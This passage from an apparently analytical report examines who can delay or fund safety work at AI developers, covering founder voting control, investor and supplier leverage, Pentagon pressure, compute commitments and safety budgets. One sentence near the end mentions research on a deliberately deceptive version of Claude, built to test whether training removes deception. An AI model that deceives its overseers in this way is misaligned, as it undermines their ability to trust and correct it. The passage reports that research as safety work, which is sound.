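| Change the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85% |
| Disclose voting results by share class | 20.1% | 65% |
| Report on the oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Tie executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |

Zuckerberg's shares defeated the two proposals about voting rights. The two AI proposals would have failed even without his votes, because at least two thirds of the other votes were against them. One of them, from an advocacy group called the National Legal and Policy Center, asked Meta for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly in its AI. The board answered that Meta's risk reviews and privacy disclosures made the report unnecessary. Some investors may have agreed, and others may have seen little point in supporting a proposal that was bound to lose.

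Neither AI proposal would have delayed a model, because one called for a report and the other for an assessment. None of the ten proposals called for Meta to limit a training run or a release, so the votes don't show how outside shareholders would have voted on such a limit.

Meta's history on child safety shows how long a controlling founder can ignore a warning. According to The Straits Times, Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so he bears roughly $2.3 billion of the maximum cost through his shares, while other shareholders, who could not change the policy, bear the rest.

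### The Muse delay

On September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg responded on X to a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower AI development. He wrote that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. He said Meta did this as part of its everyday work, without first asking its competitors to do the same. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent.

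The delay is the best public evidence that a founder with full control can hold back a product. Shareholders who wanted the revenue sooner couldn't force a launch. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Zuckerberg didn't have to worry about persuading a funder or winning over a divided board.

However, Zuckerberg did not explain in his post who proposed the delay, what the tests found or when Meta had planned to launch. Meta may have needed some of that time for ordinary engineering work on Muse. He was also arguing that each developer can set its own safe pace, so he had a reason to present the delay as a safety decision.

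He argued that developers would be careful without outside pressure because people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. These incentives should work fairly well for faults that customers notice or courts can trace to a model. They are weaker when the harm falls on people who never used the product, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

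Zuckerberg also said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Few developers make public commitments about how they divide their computing power. But Zuckerberg can abandon this one as easily as he made it, and it does not reserve any computing power for safety research.

Meta's board has two committees that deal with AI. The audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including in AI development, and regularly meets with managers about AI. The risk and strategy committee oversees strategic risks to Meta's products. When the board described these duties to shareholders, it did not claim that either committee could halt a model. Even if a committee had that power, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace its members.

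### SpaceX and the end of xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 xAI had given up that status. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable purpose. The duty that came with the status was lenient, but outsiders didn't notice the change for more than a year, until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025.

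xAI later merged with X, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired the combined business, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Before SpaceX listed on the stock market in 2026, Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes, as investingLive (2026) reported. After the listing he was due to keep more than 82%, according to the account of the amended prospectus in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026).

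Class B shareholders also elect a majority of SpaceX's directors regardless of the overall vote, according to Fortune (2026). Musk, who is both chief executive and board chair, would therefore control the board even if new share issues cut his overall vote below half, as long as he kept most of the Class B shares. Anthropic, by contrast, gives a similar right to trustees with no financial stake in the company.

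SpaceX does not appear to have disclosed who approves new versions of its AI model, Grok, or whether safety staff can delay one. As chief executive, Musk can decide himself or delegate the decision. He also runs Tesla and several other companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's charter lets him run businesses that compete with it. Someone running so many companies has little time to examine each release, so the managers who prepare Grok's launches may often have the real authority.

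Musk could afford to pause AI development. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Outside shareholders cannot make him cut those losses. So far, this shows that he will accept losses to build AI, not that he would accept them to delay it. Infobae reports that he supported Amodei's call for slower development. But Musk needs nobody's agreement to slow SpaceX's own training, so whether he does would be better evidence of his views than an endorsement.

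### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. For at least two years, DeepMind refused to disclose the board's members or discussions. The Guardian asked both companies about it several times and received one on-the-record answer, from DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in January 2016. He said the board had convened and was making good progress, but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it ever refused anything.

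DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. They considered a form common among nonprofits, because the founders believed that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would instead review DeepMind's research and its uses. The *Wall Street Journal* reported these details, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts its report.

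DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards Google owned DeepMind and, in Grossman and Hart's terms, held every right that the sale agreement had not given away. An agreement to create an ethics board does little to limit an owner who can choose the board's members and keep its work secret. The founders could have threatened to resign, but resigning would have meant leaving behind DeepMind's technology and Google's money and computers.

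Google would not give up formal authority over DeepMind in the failed talks, but this is not evidence that it overruled the lab on safety. There is no well-documented case of Google forcing the lab to release a model that DeepMind's leaders thought dangerous.

### Who decides at Google now?

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. He reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, again through shares with ten votes each. They could replace the board if they agreed, but neither has a majority alone.

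Under the February 2025 version of Google's safety framework, internal councils review models that approach dangerous levels of capability. Google employees run these councils, and it isn't clear from the framework whether Hassabis or Pichai can overrule them. Alphabet's management divides the company's chips among DeepMind, Google's other products and its cloud customers. It has announced no minimum share for safety research, so a safety team that needs more computing power has to persuade its managers.

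Hassabis may still have a good deal of real authority, because he and his researchers know far more about their models than Alphabet's directors do. If they recommended a delay, Google might well agree. But that influence depends on Google's trust, and Hassabis has no independent right to stop Pichai from releasing the model anyway.

### What control of the votes does not provide

Zuckerberg and Musk easily meet two of the four conditions for an effective veto. Their authority is broad enough to cover the budget, computing power, training and releases. Their vetoes would also survive most retaliation, because directors and investors cannot remove them. Employees could not take away the founder's votes, but they could still leave for a competitor during a long halt, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do after Altman's dismissal.

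Timely information is harder to get when a founder holds all the authority. A founder can own most of the votes and still not know whether a safety test was any good, and staff may hesitate to bring bad news to someone who can end their careers. At a company with an independent board, staff could take their evidence to directors who can overrule the chief executive.

A founder who controls the company can decide whether to delay a release on their own judgment. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so a delay that lowers the company's value by $1 billion costs him about $130 million. Other shareholders bear the rest of the loss and cannot stop him. This control makes it easier for a founder who is worried about a model to hold it back, but a founder who thinks the worries are exaggerated can release it just as freely, and people outside the company may suffer most of the harm.

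There is stronger public evidence that a founder can hold back a product than that nobody can stop a founder from releasing one. Meta delayed Muse, although the details come from Zuckerberg. No comparable public example shows Zuckerberg or Musk releasing a model after safety staff formally objected, but such a dispute could easily stay secret because these companies don't publish internal objections. The founders' voting rights are enough to show the danger, and they also let a founder end a halt early. If Zuckerberg had changed his mind about Muse after two weeks, nobody at Meta could have made him wait the remaining months.

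## What can investors, suppliers and large customers block?

Mark Zuckerberg can ignore Meta's other shareholders partly because Meta's advertising business pays for its AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to get money and computing power from other companies, and some of those companies can obstruct a decision without casting a vote. An investor can withhold consent that the developer needs or attach conditions to its funding. A supplier can hold back computing power, and a customer can stop buying.

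### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a license to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. The license did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the nonprofit's board alone could decide when OpenAI had reached it. The board therefore had the formal authority to deny Microsoft access to the most powerful future models, though it never did so.

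In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft had more leverage over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to replace investors' capped claims on its profits with ordinary shares, and it needed Microsoft's agreement to exchange Microsoft's claim. The talks lasted months, and the companies announced a final agreement on October 28, 2025, the day the restructuring closed.

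According to Microsoft and OpenAI's joint announcement, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Its license to OpenAI's models and products now runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI. An independent panel must confirm any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, so the nonprofit's board can no longer end Microsoft's access on its own judgment. A further amendment in April 2026 made the license non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud.

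These rights protect Microsoft's investment, but the published terms do not let Microsoft halt an OpenAI model on safety grounds. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board approved it. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. Microsoft could bypass the review because it had the model and its own product to put it in. It is unclear from the published terms whether Microsoft could do the same if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halted a model.

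### Money with a deadline

Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024. According to press reports, they could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert its business into an ordinary for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank disclosed that it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025.

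SoftBank had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but the directors knew that OpenAI could lose $20 billion it was planning to spend if they rejected the restructuring or took too long to decide. As the deadline approached, they would have had less time to find the money elsewhere. A director could still vote against the plan, but had to be willing to explain the loss to everyone whose project depended on the money.

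Despite the condition, investors did not get the restructuring that OpenAI had first proposed. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, the nonprofit kept control of the business, and SoftBank still paid in full. The deadline may have helped the attorneys general, since OpenAI stood to lose money if it did not settle with them before the end of the year.

Anthropic has accepted a condition that could affect releases more directly. Under a March 2026 deal with the chip maker Broadcom, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which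 relays reporting by Fortune. With all the notes issued, the higher rate would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion more a year. A long delay to an important model could trigger that penalty, even though Broadcom has no say over the model and may know nothing about its safety tests.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

In January 2025 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had used the agency's legal powers to obtain information about the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. To varying degrees, the cloud companies had received shares, a portion of revenue, exclusivity, and rights to be consulted or to control some decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

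FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The report was a study of competition and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. It describes how a supplier can gain influence through a computing contract rather than through the board.

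The sums have since grown much larger. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, and Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has also agreed to lend up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a milestone in computing capacity. Amazon's shares have no votes, and it has no director or observer on the board. But if Anthropic's directors decided to add computing capacity more slowly, the company could lose some of the loan.

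Anthropic owns little of the equipment it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Lenders pay for much of the equipment and rely on Anthropic's promise to rent it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Broadcom and Google help by backing that promise, because lenders have seen both companies honor their debts through many changes in the market. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, Broadcom could owe up to $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Without such guarantees, Anthropic would have to pay more for its machines or wait longer for them.

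Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to their own cloud customers. Those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three develop competing models, and Financial Express (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the cloud companies could give their own products better prices, better placement or more computing power.

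There is some evidence that suppliers have withheld capacity. Anthropic said in a draft prospectus that the three companies increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. This raised Anthropic's costs but did not stop it from growing. It bought capacity from smaller cloud companies and SpaceX, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under a long contract. It can also run its models on four makes of chip, so it depends less on any one supplier than a developer tied to a single design.

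SpaceX could do more damage at short notice. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are running, and from early 2027 either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reports that SpaceX can also take the machines back if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". If that report is right and Elon Musk decides what counts as harm, he has something close to a safety veto over part of a competitor's computing power, and he could equally use it for commercial reasons.

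Using it would also be expensive for him. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that by November 2026 SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to the two companies. A supplier in that position can bargain over price but would hesitate to cut off a customer that pays $37 billion a year.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's restrictions

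In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop the two restrictions by February 27, 2026, and Anthropic refused.

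President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the original contract, because military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department, and some might drop it altogether to be safe. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline.

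Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government may punish a developer in this way for keeping a safeguard.

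Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Some of that loss may have occurred, but other customers more than made up for it. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and another 47% in the third. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, though the five largest together accounted for about a quarter.

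The Pentagon therefore failed to make Anthropic drop the restrictions by its deadline. But Anthropic could only refuse the use of its own model, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor. A developer with one dominant customer would have found it much harder to refuse. Outside pressure can also work against safety, since the Pentagon was using its buying power to try to remove a safeguard.

### A worked example of committed spending

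*Committed spending* is money that a company has contracted to pay and cannot cheaply get out of paying. It limits what anyone can later block, including directors and trustees who had no part in signing the contracts.

Anthropic's first public prospectus gave no total for the deals it described. Tom's Hardware added them up and got roughly $800 billion, including some estimates. Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Neither figure includes the $125 billion to $150 billion it expects to spend on further Google chips, or more than $20 billion for AMD chips, because those deals set no fixed amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

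The largest named commitments are much harder to get out of than typical supply contracts. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the machines.

| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121 billion, to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
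| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion, to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion, into 2033 | Only after a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41 billion, into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, because Lambda missed a deadline |

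The technology analyst Nick Patience, who is the source for Lambda's missed deadline, also says that the Nscale deal depends on financing that nobody has yet found. Across all of Anthropic's contracts, about $214 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so is firm.

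These figures show how much Anthropic could pay if a safety decision slowed its growth. The first four come from the November 2 filing.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the year to September 30, 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by December 31, 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Due from 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30, 2026 | $132 billion |
| New money from the listing and a planned sale of shares to suppliers, before fees | About $105 billion |
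| Annual revenue at October's pace | $81 billion |

International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share* gives figures for the new capital. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) gives the pace of revenue, which rose by $10 billion in October.

Anthropic could afford to hold back a new model for three months. Suppose its revenue stopped growing during the delay, instead of rising as fast as it did in October, and caught up as soon as the delay ended. Anthropic would lose about $3.75 billion of revenue, which is less than 3% of the cash it had in September. It would owe suppliers about $17 billion over those three months, but it would owe that even without the delay.

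If the directors decided to release nothing more capable until the end of 2030, and revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion over those four and a quarter years and owe $447.5 billion for computing power. This assumes that the $447.5 billion includes the first year's payments, that every supplier delivers, and that Anthropic cancels nothing and borrows nothing. After covering the gap from its cash and the new money, it would have about $134 billion left for everything else, or $32 billion a year. Its other costs were running at about $31 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would reach 2031 with almost no money and nearly $448 billion still to pay.

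This is a rough calculation, and revenue would probably fall if competitors kept releasing better models. But Anthropic could also cut its costs by about $37 billion a year from mid-2027 by leaving the SpaceX contract. Its contracts require it to pay for computing power but don't require it to train models with it, so it could use the machines for something else. At most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, who wanted more than it could supply. If the board stopped a training run, Anthropic could use the machines to serve those customers and recover some of the money, at least until it had met their demand.

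The commitments therefore leave plenty of room for a delay of a few months, but much less for several years of deliberately slow growth.

### The grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it hoped to improve OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

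Unlike SoftBank, the foundation got a vote and a director's access to information. But Karnofsky had only one vote, and the foundation's money soon became a small part of OpenAI's budget. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, over 30 times the grant. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, after the grant had run out. No public record shows him blocking a model or a budget, though he may have changed plans privately.

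His independence was also open to question. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. Such ties can make it awkward for a director to oppose the people involved.

### Do funders hold the real veto?

Microsoft has had power over OpenAI's plans when OpenAI needed something that only Microsoft could give. OpenAI could not finish its restructuring without Microsoft. In July 2025, Microsoft's license also reportedly helped to stop OpenAI's $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a coding startup that did not want Microsoft to get its technology. Microsoft played a part in reversing Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 too, but this does not by itself show that whoever pays for an AI developer controls it.

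Developers have been able to refuse funders without such a hold or find alternatives to them. Musk was OpenAI's largest early donor, and by early 2018 he wanted control of it. The other leaders refused, so he left the board and later stopped donating. OpenAI found other donors and then Microsoft. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board unanimously rejected the offer. At Anthropic, the three large cloud companies limited the capacity they would supply, and Anthropic rented machines from Musk.

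A funder's veto therefore depends on how easily the developer can replace the money. This became much easier for Anthropic in November 2026, when investors asked for several times as many shares as it was selling. If a large fund had refused to buy until Anthropic doubled its testing staff, another would probably have taken the shares. There is no well-known case of a major investor withholding money from a leading developer until it did more safety work.

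Lenders could still stop an expansion if enough of them pulled back at once. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that without it, machines may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. Patience reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, was already paying about 15% on its unsecured bonds, and that Nvidia had promised to be selective about which of these cloud companies it supports. If credit became scarce, developers would have to slow down whether or not their models were safe, and their safety teams would compete for fewer machines.

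## Who decides how much is spent on safety?

Safety teams have to compete with other teams in their company for money, people and chips, even when the company can borrow easily. Managers draft the budget and divide the chips, so they make most of the decisions that affect a safety team's daily work, usually without any public record.

### How a request moves through a developer

Suppose a safety team wants ten more researchers and enough chips for a large experiment. Its leader asks the head of research, who has similar requests from other teams. A team that gets too little can ask again or appeal to someone more senior.

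The most detailed public account of this process concerns OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set computing budgets at quarterly meetings, and that between meetings researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. According to Quartz's summary of Fortune's reporting, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, repeatedly refused to give one safety team more than its budget.

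| Step | Usual decider | What is publicly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Request for staff and chips | Leader of the safety team | Requests for chips at OpenAI; little about headcount anywhere |
| Division of chips | Senior research managers | Quarterly meetings at OpenAI in 2024 |
| Extra requests between meetings | Head of research | "Flex" requests at OpenAI, some of which McGrew refused |
| Appeal | Probably the chief executive, then the board | No known procedure at any main developer |

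There seems to be no comparable account of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Without an appeal procedure, a safety team has to rely on a sympathetic executive or threaten to resign. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, but it has no stated right to reserve chips for research.

### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI set a goal of solving the problem within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

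The promise was ambiguous from the start. "Secured" could mean the chips OpenAI was already using, or everything it had under contract, including machines not yet delivered. The schedule was also unclear. A source told Fortune that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

All of Fortune's sources said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OODA Loop relays a team member's account that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of that amount, and that this stopped the team from doing its work.

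Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the preceding months. Sutskever resigned the same week. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. By August, at least eight more researchers had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder, according to a later Fortune article (2024) on departures among safety staff.

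That summer, OpenAI said its promise had always covered safety work across the company and was still being kept. But the 2023 announcement had tied the computing power to the new team's work, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check its claim. The reports of refused requests come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms. Leike's public complaint makes the reports more credible, although he gave no figures either.

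Sutskever's seat on the board did not secure the computing power. He was a director for the team's first four months, and Fortune's sources said the team had never received its promised share. A director can vote to dismiss the chief executive but can't easily use that vote to get a team more chips in a given month. The promise also had no schedule and no agreed way to measure compliance, and nobody outside management could enforce it.

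### How a fixed promise shrinks

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have fallen as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and the total doubled every year. The table shows the team's share of each year's total under three readings of the promise.

| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
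|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading, the team gets 80 units over the four years. It would need 300 to receive 20% of each year's total.

Doubling every year is a modest assumption. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If computing power grew as fast as that spending, a fixed amount that started as 20% of the total would fall to about 5% after one year.

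The smaller share matters less if the team's experiments stay the same size, since 20 units would cover as many of them in the fourth year as in the first. But safety researchers often need to study the newest models. If each experiment on the newest model took eight times as many units by the fourth year, the team could run only an eighth as many.

### What has replaced the promise

Since then, no leading developer appears to have promised its safety researchers a fixed share of computing power. Instead, developers have published some measurements, adopted safeguards that use computing power, and funded outside researchers.

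When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it said new safety monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The number is familiar from the Superalignment promise, but that promise was for research on controlling future models, while this money pays for watching models that OpenAI already runs. Monitoring costs should rise with the number of agents, so if OpenAI runs twice as many, it needs about twice as much monitoring, unless it finds a cheaper method or relaxes the requirement.

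Anthropic began publishing the share of computing power it uses for safety in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* said the company planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Monitoring would make a fall in the share harder to hide, but it would not oblige Anthropic to prevent one.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. The researchers are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the risk of badly designed regulation.

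### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published the clearest figure. From July 13 to 20, 2026, 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work, such as testing models and studying how they work internally, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research and development driven by AI agents, the safety share was 12%. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

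Safety work at Anthropic used roughly $380 million of computing power in the first half of 2026, assuming that about 70% of the company's computing and infrastructure costs went on research and development and that the July week was typical. That is a little over 2% of its revenue for the period. The estimate excludes salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research.

Anthropic gave investors no figure for safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did say in the draft that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

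Developers publish even less about safety staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its safety center had more than ten technical staff. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The index grades safety practices rather than spending, so a good grade doesn't necessarily mean a large budget.

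In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after security incidents that year. Mint puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the previous 12 months, which implies a workforce of around 5,300, so about 3% of staff moved. The transfer shows that executives can move people quickly when they want to. But it's unclear how many of the engineers worked on preventing severe harm, since customers also pay for reliability and privacy.

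OpenAI and its nonprofit have announced larger sums for outside work. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). In March, the OpenAI Foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the next year, having earlier pledged $25 billion without a time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The $1 billion also has to cover health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children. In 2024, the Foundation gave away only $7.6 million, of which about $2 million went to an AI safety fund and to safety research at Berkeley (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

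These grants may produce useful research, but they don't give OpenAI's own safety teams more chips. Even so, OpenAI mentioned the Foundation's pledge when the Future of Life Institute asked about its plan for keeping advanced AI controllable. Anthropic has its own charitable arrangement, for which it issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary, according to Mint. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the final offer price of $83 each. This arrangement is also separate from the budget for testing Claude.

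### Why the figures are hard to compare

A single project can make a model both safer and more useful. For example, developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones, which can make it less likely to help with a crime and more likely to follow a customer's instructions. One company might count all of this training as safety work, while another counts none of it.

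Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power for research and development. It uses 6 for work that only improves safety and 10 for work that improves both safety and the product. It could honestly report a safety share of either 6% or 16%.

Anthropic's reason for building powerful models also makes the distinction harder to draw. In 2023 the company believed it had to build advanced models to lead on safety, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was working on a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether ordinary training would remove the deception. This was safety research, but it required an advanced model to modify. On this view, part of the cost of training Claude could count as safety spending.

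The developers also measure different things. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing over one week, and a large training run that week would have lowered it. OpenAI's 20% is the overhead of monitoring. Reports differ even on what Anthropic's figures cover. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% to 12% as spending on "safety monitoring", while Infobae includes research and testing.

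Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking spending and researchers' time, as well as whether safety is progressing as fast as capabilities. Safety progress is harder to measure than spending, but tracking it matters because a company could double its safety budget and still have safety fall behind capabilities.

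### Does control of the budget outweigh the right to halt a release?

A committee reviewing a release can only consider evidence that somebody has paid to produce, so whoever sets the testing budget can influence the decision months before the committee meets.

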